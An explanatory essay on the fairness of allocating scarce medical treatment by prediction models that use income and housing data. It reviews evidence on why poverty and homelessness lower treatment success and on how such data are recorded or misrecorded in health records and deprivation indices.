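# Allocating medical treatment by algorithm with income and housing as predictors, and the fairness objections

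## What is predicted and what is allocated

Hospitals and clinics use statistical models to predict how individual patients will fare, and some use the predictions to decide who receives a treatment. Data on income and housing can make these predictions more accurate. People who are poor or lack stable housing often do worse on a treatment, partly because they can't easily get to follow-up appointments or because they have nowhere to keep their medicines. A hospital that favours the patients most likely to do well will therefore tend to pass them over. People in medicine, statistics, philosophy and law disagree about whether and when this is unfair.

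In a hypothetical case, two patients have the same disease at the same stage, with the same test results. Both want a six-month treatment that requires weekly clinic visits and a medicine that must be kept cold. One rents a flat with a fridge and has a working phone. The other lives in a shelter, has no fridge of her own, and is hard for the clinic to reach. The clinic has one place left. A model based on past records estimates that the chance of successful treatment is 80% for the tenant and 60% for the woman in the shelter.

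If both figures are right, the 20-point gap comes from logistical barriers, or practical obstacles to completing treatment, and not from anything in her blood or scans. The gap holds under usual delivery, meaning the way this clinic ordinarily provides the treatment, without extra help for patients who face these barriers.

### Prediction models

A clinical prediction model is a formula that takes recorded facts about a patient and returns an estimate, usually the probability of a health outcome. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for such models, defines the usual vocabulary. The recorded facts are called predictors, and they may describe the individual (age, blood pressure) or a group the individual belongs to (country). The outcome the model estimates is called the target. Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is present now, and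 prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as death or a missed appointment.

Such a model can be very small. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, describe UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. The 2018 version used five yes-or-no predictors: age under twelve months, a category combining sex and circumcision, race, a fever above 39°C, and whether the fever had another apparent source. Its developers used hospital records to set the weight of each answer. For a new child, the calculator adds the weights that apply and converts the sum into a probability of infection. (In 2022 the developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infection.) Other models have hundreds of predictors and no equation that a person could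 read, but they have the same parts.

The meaning of a 60% probability for one woman is less obvious. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that nobody can measure an individual's risk the way a nurse measures blood pressure. A model in effect looks up how often the outcome occurred among other people with similar recorded features, and there are many ways to define "similar". If tenants and shelter residents were equally common among past patients with these test results, a model without housing among its predictors would give both patients 70%. Both models could be well calibrated, meaning that their predicted rates match the observed ones. For example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk would have the outcome. So the woman's 60% is accurate for a group that the developers defined partly by housing.

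The choice of target also matters, and developers often settle for whatever the records contain. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known American case in which an algorithm selected patients for preventive programmes by predicting health-care costs as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm rated them healthier than White patients with equivalent conditions and selected too few of them. Replacing the cost target dealt with the disparity. The clinic with one place left must also choose a target. "Success" could mean cure, survival at one year or finishing the course, and housing probably has more to do with finishing than with how the disease responds to each dose.

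### How a probability reaches a decision

Some clinics apply a fixed cut-off. UTICalc recommends taking a urine sample by catheter, which is unpleasant for a small child, when the probability of infection reaches 2%. A companion model then adds the laboratory results and recommends antibiotics when the probability reaches 5%. A cut-off like this balances the harm of a needless procedure against the harm of a missed infection, and it doesn't depend on how many other children are waiting.

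Where treatment is scarce, a ranked list replaces the cut-off. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) explains that capacity then sets the threshold, so a unit with ten beds takes the first ten patients on the list. Only the order matters, not the size of the gaps between scores. The woman in the shelter would therefore lose the place whether the gap between the two patients was one point or twenty.

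A model's output may also be only advice. Anderson and colleagues stress that clinicians weigh it alongside the patient's preferences and the costs, and do not always follow it.

None of this requires a formula. A doctor who considers a patient's housing and thinks "she won't come back" has made a prediction, with weights that nobody wrote down. Kent and colleagues describe informal rationing at the bedside, where staff treat old and very sick patients less aggressively because they expect them to do badly. The problem would therefore remain without the software. Paulus and Kent argue that replacing an algorithm with a human decision-maker only hides the unfairness, whereas a written formula at least lets other people inspect it. That seems right about inspection, though it assumes that somebody outside the hospital can see the formula.

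### Organs, programmes and treatments that are not scarce

Donor hearts are scarce and each can go to only one patient, so any reason for giving a heart to one patient is also a reason for refusing someone else. Paulus and Kent call predictions in such settings "polar", meaning that one end of the scale is always better for the patient, who benefits from a high place on the list rather than from an accurate forecast. Their other examples include intensive care and disease management programmes.

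A programme with limited places is also polar in this sense, but its limits are less fixed. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, use the example of a lifestyle programme for people close to developing diabetes, which a health system might offer to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk. The number of places depends on staff and money. Unlike a transplant team on the day a heart arrives, a health system can change its supply, so it could open more places, or spend part of the budget on taxi fares and a fridge at the shelter. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that enlarging a scarce resource may serve the underlying policy goal better than reallocating it at the margin.

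A clinician may also withhold a treatment that is not scarce because it seems futile or too risky. If the clinic had plenty of medicine, refusing it to the woman in the shelter would not leave more for anyone else. The refusal could be justified only if treatment would do her no good, or would harm her or, with some infections, the people around her. For many ordinary decisions of this type, such as whether to take a statin, Paulus and Kent see no fairness problem beyond accuracy, because doctor and patient both want the best available forecast and an error in either direction does harm.

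Futility fits that picture badly, because a patient who wants treatment and a hospital that thinks it pointless do not share a goal, even when supplies are ample. The evidence is also weak. Kent and colleagues cite a proposed standard under which a treatment counts as futile if it has failed in the last 100 cases, so that a physician could be confident that at most 3% of patients would survive. They report that models fall far short of this standard in almost all clinical contexts. Treating the woman in the shelter, at 60%, would be far from futile under any such definition.

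A low predicted chance of success can influence a patient's treatment even when nothing is being rationed. A calculator introduced in 2007 estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, and it gave lower chances to African American and Hispanic women. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, reliance on the calculator disproportionately steered non-White women towards further caesareans, and the worse outcomes behind the lower scores were probably due to factors such as income, education and type of insurance. The developers removed race from the calculator in 2021.

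Ladin and colleagues note that a shared decision about a treatment may become a competition for that same treatment when resources run short. During the Covid pandemic, some US states promoted the use of models that predict the risk of hospitalisation to decide who should have priority for drugs such as Paxlovid.

### Need, risk, success and gain

People often argue that treatment should go to those who "need" it or would "benefit" from it, but these words refer to several different quantities.

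Need is how badly off a patient is, or will be, without care. It is partly a moral notion, and no record measures it directly. Risk without treatment is narrower. It is the probability of a bad outcome if the patient does not get the treatment in question. Liu and colleagues note that giving priority to those at highest risk may match intuitive ideas of need, which helps explain why the two are so often confused. They differ when a patient is in great danger and this treatment can't help her, though she still needs care of some kind.

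Expected success is the probability of a good outcome if the patient does get the treatment. Gain is the difference that the treatment makes. In the notation that Liu and colleagues use, Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. If 1 stands for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, then for patients with recorded features X:

- risk without treatment = 1 − P(Y(0) = 1 | X)
- expected success = P(Y(1) = 1 | X)
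- gain = P(Y(1) = 1 | X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

A patient with a 40% chance of recovering untreated and a 70% chance with treatment has a 60% risk of not recovering if untreated, an expected success of 70% and a gain of 30 percentage points. A clinic can rank patients by any of the three. Ranking by risk prioritizes patients who would do worst without treatment, ranking by success prioritizes those who would do best with it, and ranking by gain prioritizes those whose outcome it would improve most. These rankings can differ a good deal. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews studies of blood pressure treatment and health insurance in which the people at highest risk were not reliably the ones who gained most.

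Gain is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment. Kent and colleagues consider it almost impossible to forecast reliably without randomised data, and say that hospitals use prognosis as an imperfect substitute. In critical care, this substitution assumes that all patients would do about equally badly untreated. If that holds, ranking patients by expected success gives the same order as ranking them by gain. But if the tenant would have a fair chance of recovering without the treatment and the woman in the shelter would not, he could have the higher expected success and still gain less from being treated.

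Success and gain also depend on what "with treatment" includes. The woman's 60% applies to the treatment as this clinic delivers it. Adding a fridge at the shelter and a visiting nurse makes it a different treatment for prediction, even though the medicine is the same, and the old records have no figure for it unless some past patients received it in that form.

### Income, housing and neighbourhood as variables

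A socioeconomic predictor is a fact about a patient's material circumstances that a model uses to estimate a medical outcome. Income is usually reported in a survey, often in bands, or inferred from the patient's type of insurance. Housing instability means lacking secure accommodation, and ranges from moving often or staying with friends to living in shelters or on the street. Two patients with the same housing entry in their records may therefore face quite different obstacles. Ladin and colleagues list housing instability, transport, food, utilities and personal safety as five subjects on which US federal quality measures called for screening. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (2026) notes that wide-scale screening has still not become standard practice, partly because health systems lack the resources for it.

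The British heart-risk calculator QRISK includes the Townsend score, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation based on census figures for the area where the patient lives. Everyone in the area gets the same score, so a woman in a shelter on a prosperous street would count as prosperous. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, compared individual and area measures across nine chronic conditions, using survey answers from a large US research programme. Income and education generally captured most of the disease-related signal in the individual answers, but many of the risk scores still improved when the researchers added area measures.

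Any of these variables can be missing, out of date or wrong, and a model may then misjudge poor patients. Paulus and Kent call this bias and distinguish it from unfairness, because an allocation can be objectionable even when every prediction is correct. The prediction for the woman in the shelter is accurate, since treatment does succeed for 60% of patients in her position at this clinic. But she did not choose to live in a shelter or to lack a fridge, and the clinic could perhaps help with the fridge. The fairness question is whether an accurate prediction may count against a patient when it reflects barriers the patient did not choose.

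## How poverty and unstable housing lower the success of treatment

In the hypothetical clinic, logistical barriers caused the whole 20-point gap between the tenant and the woman in the shelter. The causes are harder to separate among real patients. People without stable housing do worse on many treatments, but on average they are also sicker and more likely to use drugs, and some get poorer care. How much a hospital could help by providing taxi fares and a fridge depends on how much of the gap comes from logistical barriers.

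### Getting to appointments

Patients can lose money by attending even a free appointment. *A cluster randomized controlled trial of extending ART refill intervals to six-monthly* (Wilkinson, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial of less frequent visits for people with HIV in Khayelitsha, a poor area of Cape Town. The researchers expected patients to save on transport and childcare and to be less likely to lose work. Losing work may be the most serious of these concerns. Hird, Radhakrishnan and Tsai (2024), in *A systematic review of approaches to improve medication adherence in homeless adults*, note that people who are poor but employed often have unpredictable hours and face heavy penalties for absence.

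A survey in Oklahoma City fits this explanation. Eshtehardi, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic Determinants of Nonadherence to Depression and Anxiety Medication*, asked 200 homeless adults with a prescription for depression whether they had taken it the day before, and 47 had not. Participants with jobs had about four times the odds of missing the dose, but only 21 of the 200 had jobs, so the estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 13). Those who had missed the dose also had a higher average income in the previous month, $482 against $233 for those who had taken it. In a group this poor, higher income may mostly be a sign of having a job that interferes with taking medication.

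Patients also have to know about the appointment. In a review of eight interview and survey studies, Begum, Murrell and Robinson‐Barella (2024), in *Tackling Inequalities in Access to Medicines for People Experiencing Homelessness*, quote a woman in a Spanish hostel who complained that clinics send details to a mobile phone or a home address, when she had neither. Other people in the same review described clinics with little tolerance for missed appointments, which led to exclusion or longer waits. A patient can therefore lose her place because of a text message she never received. (Some clinics now predict who will miss a visit and overbook accordingly.)

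Paperwork can also interrupt treatment. Fernandez, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Barriers to Medication Adherence and Retention in Care*, interviewed 16 women in South Florida who had HIV and unstable housing. One went a month without her drugs after missing an insurance application. Another described spending her day off travelling to the doctor and then to a distant site to collect her medicine. She also worried that anyone she lived with would start to wonder why she made these trips.

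It is well understood how missing a drug collection can harm a patient with HIV. The drugs suppress the virus only while she takes them. When she runs out, the virus multiplies again and may become resistant to them. Her disease can then progress, and she may pass the infection on.

### Keeping hold of the medicine

Patients without stable housing may have nowhere safe to keep a month's supply of medicine. For *Patient and Provider Perspectives on a Novel, Low-Threshold HIV PrEP Program*, Bazzi, Shaw and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 patients and 11 staff at a Boston programme that gives HIV-prevention pills to homeless people who inject drugs. A 44-year-old man who had no safe place for 30 days of pills said, "I basically live out of a backpack." The programme's pharmacy repackaged his pills into seven-day supplies and kept those he had not yet collected, so he would lose at most a week's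 pills if his backpack disappeared.

The programme also stored medicines at two drop-in sites, where staff could ask patients whether they had taken that day's pill. Some patients said they would not manage daily doses otherwise. After six months, 44% were still refilling their prescriptions, which Bazzi and colleagues describe as similar to the rate in more stably housed groups. How much the seven-day packs contributed is unknown, because the programme had also introduced same-day prescribing and street outreach, and there was no randomised comparison for the six-month figure. The packs also took staff time because the pharmacists had to phone insurers for approval.

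Patients given weekly packs have to collect their medicine about four times as often. That suited the man with the backpack, who was at the programme's sites all the time anyway. For a mother who lives an hour away by bus, weekly packs would solve the storage problem but make transport difficult. Long-acting injections require no storage at home, but the patient still has to come in for them.

Patients also lose medicine in ways other than theft. Some of the women in Florida hid their pills from the people they lived with and then could not find them. One missed doses because she was sleeping in one place while her things were in another. Another had housing and somewhere to keep the bottle, but no privacy. She varied the time of her dose so that nobody would see her take it, and if she expected company all day, she took two doses the day before.

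### Insulin without a refrigerator

Lack of a fridge seems the clearest storage barrier, and insulin is the usual example. People with diabetes who depend on insulin inject it every day, and manufacturers tell them to keep it cold.

Insulin labels are less strict about storage than many patients probably believe. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Information Regarding Insulin Storage and Switching Between Products in an Emergency*, all three American manufacturers recommend storing insulin at about 2–8°C, where unopened insulin lasts until its expiry date. But vials and cartridges, opened or not, can be kept between 15 and 30°C for up to 28 days. A standard vial holds 1,000 units, so someone who injects 40 units a day will finish it in 25 days. A newer once-weekly insulin, Awiqli, can be kept below 30°C for up to 12 weeks.

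Newer evidence suggests that the storage limits for ordinary human insulin are cautious. Cochrane's systematic review *Temperature and storage conditions for human insulin* (2023) obtained unpublished data from manufacturers and concluded that unopened human insulin can be stored at up to 25°C for six months or up to 37°C for two months without a clinically important loss of potency. In one manufacturer's tests, short-acting insulin lost 5.7% of its activity after two months at 37°C.

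Two laboratory studies in the review recorded losses of up to 18% within 28 days at 37°C, but *Efficacy of alternative cooling devices used for insulin storage without refrigeration* cites research from a refugee camp in Kenya in which several types of insulin remained effective after 28 days at temperatures that swung between 25 and 37°C. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory measurements. In the one clinical study that Cochrane found, which had eight healthy volunteers, insulin kept in a clay pot at 25–27°C for six weeks lowered blood sugar about as much as refrigerated insulin. The review covers only human insulin, so its longer limits may not apply to the modified versions that many patients now use.

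The lack of a fridge is a small barrier for a patient who collects a month's insulin at a time and sleeps in a building that stays below 30°C. It is a bigger barrier in a tent during a heatwave or a car parked in the sun. Cold is also a danger, because nobody should use insulin that has frozen. Cochrane found no data on cold conditions. Exaggerating the need for refrigeration can also do harm. The East Africa Diabetes Study Group warns in its *EADSG Guidelines* that patients who keep vials under water or in pots of sand may contaminate the insulin and develop abscesses where they inject it.

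Medicine can be stolen or lost even when heat isn't a problem. A British pharmacist quoted by Begum and colleagues had a patient with no fixed address whose insulin pens kept going missing. The pharmacist had the prescription changed to weekly dispensing and kept the rest in the pharmacy's fridge, which dealt with both the heat and the thefts. Some refrigerated medicines tolerate warmth less well than insulin, but if the medicine in the hypothetical clinic behaves like insulin, the woman in the shelter can manage without her own fridge as long as a pharmacy hands out her medicine in small amounts.

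### Cost, food, recovery and interruptions

Some patients never get the medicine because they can't pay for it. Hird and colleagues describe a Canadian survey of homeless men in which 73% of those who had left a prescription unfilled blamed the cost or a lack of drug coverage. Among men whose shelter automatically enrolled them in a drug plan, 6% had unfilled prescriptions, compared with 20% of the others.

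Homeless patients can go without medicine even when it is free. *Housing First Improves Adherence to Antipsychotic Medication Among Formerly Homeless Adults* (Rezansoff, Moniruzzaman et al., 2016) followed 165 homeless people with schizophrenia in Vancouver, none of whom paid for their antipsychotic drugs. It measured adherence by the medication possession ratio, the share of days for which a patient has collected enough medicine. Before the study began, the average ratio was below 0.5, so a typical participant lacked enough medicine more than half the time.

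Some treatments also require food at the right time. The FDA's guidance is to inject regular insulin about 30 minutes before a meal, and rapid-acting insulin no more than 15 minutes before, because a patient who injects and then doesn't eat can develop dangerously low blood sugar. Someone who relies on a soup kitchen can't always know when the next meal will come, and may reasonably decide that skipping an injection is safer than injecting and then not eating. Diuretics, which doctors prescribe for heart failure and high blood pressure, make patients urinate more often, so a person who spends the day where there are no toilets has a reason to skip them. Begum and colleagues quote a man in a Spanish hostel who said that the priority on the street is to eat and to avoid having your belongings stolen.

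After surgery, a patient needs a clean place to rest and often someone to watch for complications, and a shelter that sends its residents out every morning can't provide either. Homeless patients may also get less support after discharge. Hird and colleagues report that homeless patients leaving a psychiatric ward, who need case managers and drug coverage at that point, have less access to both than housed patients do.

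Eviction or arrest can interrupt a treatment that was going well. In Boston, clearing homeless encampments forced the HIV-prevention programme to keep changing how it worked. A man in temporary accommodation in England told researchers that he had started a new medicine in prison and had been unable to speak to anyone about its side effects. Each move may also mean a new pharmacy and a clinic that doesn't have the patient's records.

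### How large the gaps are

The most detailed figures come from a public HIV clinic in San Francisco. In *Degree of Housing Instability Shows Independent “Dose-Response” With Virologic Suppression Rates*, Clemenzi-Allen, Geng and colleagues (2018) asked 1,222 patients to circle one of six pictures showing where they lived. They counted the virus as suppressed if the patient's blood test closest to the survey, and within 90 days of it, showed fewer than 200 copies of the virus per millilitre. The virus was suppressed in 85% of patients who rented or owned their homes and in 42% of those who lived outdoors or in a vehicle. Patients in cheap hotels, on friends' sofas and in shelters also had significantly lower rates of suppression than renters and owners.

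After adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, patients living outdoors had about a sixth of the odds of suppression that renters and owners had. The researchers lacked the data to adjust for adherence and did not adjust for drug use or mental illness. Only 7% of patients, or about 85 people, lived in shelters or on the street, so the 42% comes from a small group.

Self-reported adherence shows a smaller difference. Eshtehardi and colleagues cite a study of HIV treatment at 19 urban sites in the United States, in which 44.3% of homeless patients reported nonadherence over 30 days, against 31.9% of housed patients. The gap is 12 points, compared with 43 in San Francisco, but the studies measured different things. Patients often overstate how well they take their medicine, and this study grouped all homeless patients together, whereas the 42% in San Francisco applies only to people at the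 far end of the range. Housing status is a weak guide to any individual's adherence, since more than half of the homeless patients did not report nonadherence and nearly a third of the housed patients did.

Hird and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from San Diego in which only 26% of homeless patients with schizophrenia had antipsychotic drugs for at least 80% of days, compared with 36–50% of patients in other living situations. According to HealthDay's *Most People With Schizophrenia Don't Take Meds as Directed*, 5% of the 1,619 patients were homeless, so the 26% figure is based on about 80 people. UC San Diego, where the researchers worked, reported that homeless patients and those living independently were the most likely to be nonadherent.

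Records from New York help show at what stage treatment fails. In *Homelessness and housing assistance among persons with HIV*, Wiewel, Zhong and colleagues (2023) linked health and housing data for an estimated 84,053 people with HIV. In 2018, 92% of those who were homeless had at least one HIV-related blood test, the same share as people who were neither homeless nor receiving housing assistance. But only 60% of the homeless group had a suppressed virus at their last test, compared with 85% of the other group. Homeless patients were also slightly more likely to have had two visits at least three months apart (74% compared with 70%), perhaps because doctors see patients less often when their treatment is working.

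Missed visits therefore can't explain most of New York's gap. The problem seems to arise between visits, when patients have to hold on to their pills and take them. However, the researchers could identify people as homeless only through their contact with housing services. People who avoid all public services would not appear in the homeless group, and might well avoid the clinic too.

### Sicker patients, drug use and worse care

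Homeless patients differ from housed patients in more than housing, and they often start treatment in worse health. Macklin, Samson and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular disease management and healthcare delivery for people experiencing homelessness*, report that heart and circulatory disease is three times as common among homeless people as among housed people, and that homeless people often reach a doctor late. Because of their worse health, some would do worse than housed patients even if they followed their treatment perfectly.

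Drug use may also help explain why treatment is less successful for people without stable housing. In *Social, Structural and Behavioral Determinants of Overall Health Status* (2012), Riley, Neilands and colleagues followed 288 men with HIV in San Francisco who were homeless or unstably housed, and 67% reported recent drug use. In New York, people who injected drugs made up 23% of the homeless group and 8% of those who were neither homeless nor receiving housing assistance. Mental illness is also common, and Hird and colleagues put the share of chronically homeless people with a serious psychiatric disorder at 30–40%. Such a disorder can make treatment harder to follow and can also lead a person to lose their home, in which case homelessness and nonadherence have a common cause.

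Kim, Kertesz and colleagues (2006), in *Episodic homelessness and health care utilization in a prospective cohort*, point out that depression and drug use may get worse while a person is homeless. If so, statistically adjusting for them, by comparing homeless and housed patients with similar levels of both, removes part of the effect of homelessness from the estimate. Without the adjustment, though, the estimate includes the effects of problems that began before the person became homeless. Records of when each problem started would help, but a survey of patients on a single day can't provide them.

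The behaviour of clinicians and their staff can also lower a patient's chance of success. A British nurse in the review by Begum and colleagues said that whatever a homeless patient came in with, the diagnosis usually came back to behaviour or addiction, and nobody pursued it further. One patient recalled a receptionist apologising to another visitor for the presence of two drug users in the waiting room, meaning him and his wife. In Johannesburg, a man with HIV said that if he lost his pills, staff assumed he had sold them. These are individual accounts, chosen to illustrate themes, and they don't show how often such things happen. But where they do happen, a hospital that refuses a patient treatment because of her poor prospects is refusing her partly because of its own failings.

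### What happens when patients get housing

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by assigning housing at random. In the Vancouver study, Rezansoff and colleagues randomly assigned the 165 participants to one of three arms. The two arms that provided housing followed Housing First, an approach that gives homeless people a permanent home without first requiring them to stop using drugs.

Participants in one arm of the trial chose an ordinary rented flat in the city, and a team led by a psychiatrist supported them at home and met them at least once a week. Another group had rooms in a former hotel with staff around the clock and its own pharmacy. The rest received usual care, meaning only existing services. Over an average of 2.6 years, the medication possession ratio was 0.78 in the scattered flats, 0.61 in the hotel and 0.55 under usual care. Experts regard 0.80 as adequate. The difference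 between the hotel and usual care was not statistically significant.

The hotel result is surprising if the barriers are mainly logistical. Residents had their own rooms, free medicine and a pharmacy in the building, yet they still went without the medicine almost 40% of the time. In the more successful arm, patients had a flat of their choice and a team that visited them, and the trial can't separate their effects. The trial also recorded only the medicine patients collected, and some may not have taken it.

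Results for other treatments are mixed. Hird and colleagues report that Housing First did not raise adherence to methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction. For HIV, Clemenzi-Allen and colleagues write that "housing alone" did little to improve viral suppression in two randomised trials, probably because the patients had other conditions that housing did not treat. Wiewel and colleagues cite later analyses in which housing assistance did improve suppression. In their own New York data, the virus was suppressed in 82% of people who received housing assistance and were not homeless, compared with 60% of homeless people. But that assistance was not assigned at random. The people who received it were also less likely to inject drugs, for example, and many had known about their HIV for longer.

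These studies don't provide a single percentage for the causal effect of housing. The Vancouver trial is good evidence that a home with regular staff visits can greatly improve adherence to antipsychotics, so much of the shortfall in that group was not a fixed trait of the patients. The evidence that housing alone helps much is weaker. Any gap that remains after a patient is housed is not necessarily medical, since she may still have no phone or nobody to remind her to take her pills.

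### Four months of pills in a shack

The adherence clubs of Khayelitsha are the best example of people in poor housing looking after their medicines. Each club has 25 to 30 people with HIV, who meet five times a year to collect their drugs. They normally receive a two-month supply, but get four months' worth over the new year, when many people travel. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, members have kept these supplies at home since 2012, in some cases in shacks in informal settlements, with no increase in reported losses. Heat was not a great worry either, because the drugs had to pass tests of six months at 40°C and the average daily maximum in Khayelitsha stays below 29°C even in February.

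This evidence has limits. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the programme's experience in a trial protocol to argue that six-month supplies would be safe enough to test. They give no count of losses, and some members may have kept quiet about lost pills, as the man in Johannesburg had reason to do. More importantly, the clubs admit only people who have been on treatment for at least six months and whose virus is already suppressed, so patients who kept losing their medicine would probably not have qualified.

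Even so, the clubs show that many people in very poor housing can store months of medicine. A person living in a shack has a door, usually returns to the same place every night, and has neighbours who know her. The man with the backpack in Boston had none of that. A hospital database might record both of them as unstably housed, though they need nearly opposite remedies. He did better with seven days of pills at a time, while she benefits from collecting as many months' worth as possible, because her main difficulties are the journey and the lost day of work.

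In the San Francisco survey, patients in treatment programmes and transitional housing had no permanent home, but their odds of viral suppression did not differ significantly from those of patients who rented or owned. A yes-or-no question about stable housing would have grouped them with people in shelters and on the street. Their results may be partly because such programmes have staff on hand, and because residents who keep to a programme's rules are also likely to keep to a prescription. If the woman in the hypothetical shelter has a locker and a nurse who visits on weekdays, her chances may be closer to the tenant's 80% than to the 60% that the model predicts.

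## How a model learns from income and housing data

A model can give a patient in a shelter a lower score than a tenant because of her housing only if someone has recorded where she lives. A hospital can ask her, search its own records, look up her address or buy the information. All of these methods miss or misclassify many poor patients.

### Questions, codes and notes

Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, surveyed 1,252 adults at primary care visits in Indianapolis. According to a detailed questionnaire, which the researchers used as the reference standard, 43% had unstable housing. The researchers then checked how many of these people four quicker methods would find. The methods were the short screening questions in Epic, a widely used American records system; software that searches doctors' notes for keywords; hand-written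 rules that combine entries in the record; and a machine-learning model trained on the record and on neighbourhood data.

| Method | Share of unstably housed patients it found | Share of flagged patients who were unstably housed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | 62% | 87% |
| Keyword search of notes | 6% | 86% |
| Rules applied to the record | 9% | 69% |
| Machine-learning model | 62% | 57% |

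The screening questions did best, but they missed more than a third of the people with unstable housing and 73% of those under financial strain. Patients may also be less open with a clinic that is deciding their treatment than they were with these researchers.

The wording of screening questions greatly affects how many patients are recorded as having financial strain or unstable housing. In *Feasible and acceptable social drivers of health screening among patients with chronic liver disease*, one questionnaire found financial strain in 43% of patients and another in 8%. The second counted only people who found it "hard" or "very hard" to pay for basics, and adding those who answered "somewhat hard" would have raised its figure to 36%. Questions about affording the rent or mortgage and bills found housing instability in 24% of patients, while a questionnaire that also covered mould, pests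 and leaks found it in 48%. An entry for housing instability may therefore mean overdue rent in one hospital's data and a damp flat in another's.

American hospitals can also record homelessness and other housing problems with a diagnosis code from the Z59 group, but staff often don't. *Accuracy of ICD-10 Diagnostic Codes for Identifying Housing Instability* examined 14,562 patients of a health programme for homeless people and found that only 28% of those with unstable housing had the code. Of the patients with a code, 98% had unstable housing, but this is little evidence that the code is accurate, because more than 99% of all patients in the programme had unstable housing.

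*Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap among pregnant women in a large US health system. Of 182 women whose notes described current or past housing instability, 33 (18%) had a code for it. The share is probably lower among patients in general, because the researchers searched mainly among women who already had such a code or the word "homeless" in their notes. Codes can also be out of date. One in ten women whose notes described stable housing had a housing-instability code, possibly from another period of their lives.

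When housing codes are missing from some records, a model can give different scores to patients in the same housing. Suppose the hypothetical clinic has records of 950 tenants, 80% of whom did well, and 50 shelter residents, 60% of whom did. If staff gave the code to only 14 of the shelter residents, and those 14 were typical, a model would estimate a 60% chance of success for patients with the code and 79% for everyone else. Two women from the same shelter could then get scores 19 points apart because only one had told a nurse where she slept. If the clinic ranks patients by expected success, the woman who told the nurse would rank below the other.

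Doctors' notes contain details that codes leave out, but the keyword search in Indianapolis found only 6% of the unstably housed patients. Vest and colleagues point out that a patient has to mention a housing problem and a clinician has to decide to write it down before it appears in the notes. Language models can find more in the notes than a keyword search does, but they can't find housing problems that were never recorded.

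Address fields also cause errors. *Change in address in electronic health records as an early marker of homelessness* initially identified homeless patients by any of several signs, including a record that gave the hospital's address as the patient's home. When the researchers read the charts of ten patients who met their criteria, they found that five had qualified because of the hospital address and that nothing else in those charts suggested homelessness. They dropped the criterion.

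### Poor people in expensive districts

A hospital that has never asked about a patient's income can still look up data on her neighbourhood. The best-known American measure is the Area Deprivation Index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes for census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. It combines 17 census measures, including poverty, schooling, overcrowding, income and home values. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index from census data and showed that two of these measures determine almost the whole score.

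The index's publishers calculate the score by multiplying each measure by a weight and adding the results. The weights come from a 2003 study that had first standardised the measures to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, but the publishers applied them to the raw numbers. A poverty rate is a fraction between 0 and 1, whereas a home value is in the tens or hundreds of thousands. In Petterson's worked example, a block group where 41% of people live below one and a half times the poverty line gets 0.41 × 0.1037 = 0.04 points for that measure. Its median home value of $96,800 contributes 96,800 × −0.0688, or about −6,660. Income and home value together make up about 99% of the score, and the other 15 measures make up the rest.

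The index therefore understates deprivation in cities where property is expensive. It uses the values of owner-occupied homes only, so a few costly houses can make a district look prosperous even if nearly everyone else there is a poor tenant. Nearly all of Washington, DC, falls in the three least deprived tenths of the national ranking. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has used the index to give extra money to groups of doctors with deprived patients, with a threshold at the 85th percentile. No block group in Washington reaches that threshold, but Petterson calculates that 16% would if the measures were standardised. In California, the share would rise from 1.5% to 16%, while in Kansas, where homes are cheaper, it would fall from 30% to 13%.

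The index's publishers defended it by citing nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. Petterson replies that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation will correlate with health. That seems right, since an index can track health across the whole country and still misrank poor areas of Washington. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* found the same pattern when it compared the index with one that leaves out housing prices. In 6.3% of US census tracts, the tract's positions on the two indices differed by at least six tenths of the ranking. The largest differences tended to be in urban areas with expensive homes and many poor families.

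Stanford's *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)* corrects the arithmetic by standardising the measures. But a standardised index still gives a shelter resident the same score as her wealthy neighbours, and the problem grows with the size of the area. The University of Wisconsin recommends using its index only for block groups and warns that nobody has validated it for five-digit postcodes, yet some medical models use figures for whole counties.

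### Purchased data and the FICO score

Some health insurers buy information about their members. *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* (Tan, Hatef and colleagues, 2020) reports that American insurers have obtained data on household size, income and wealth from credit reporting agencies. One company collects voter registrations, police and court records, and histories of evictions and debts secured on property. An old eviction record doesn't show whether the person has since found a home, and someone who has only ever slept on friends' sofas has no eviction record. It is hard to establish how often such data are wrong because many of the models are trade secrets. The paper mentions a developer that described how well its socioeconomic score worked for the top and bottom tenths of patients but didn't describe how well it worked for the 80% in between.

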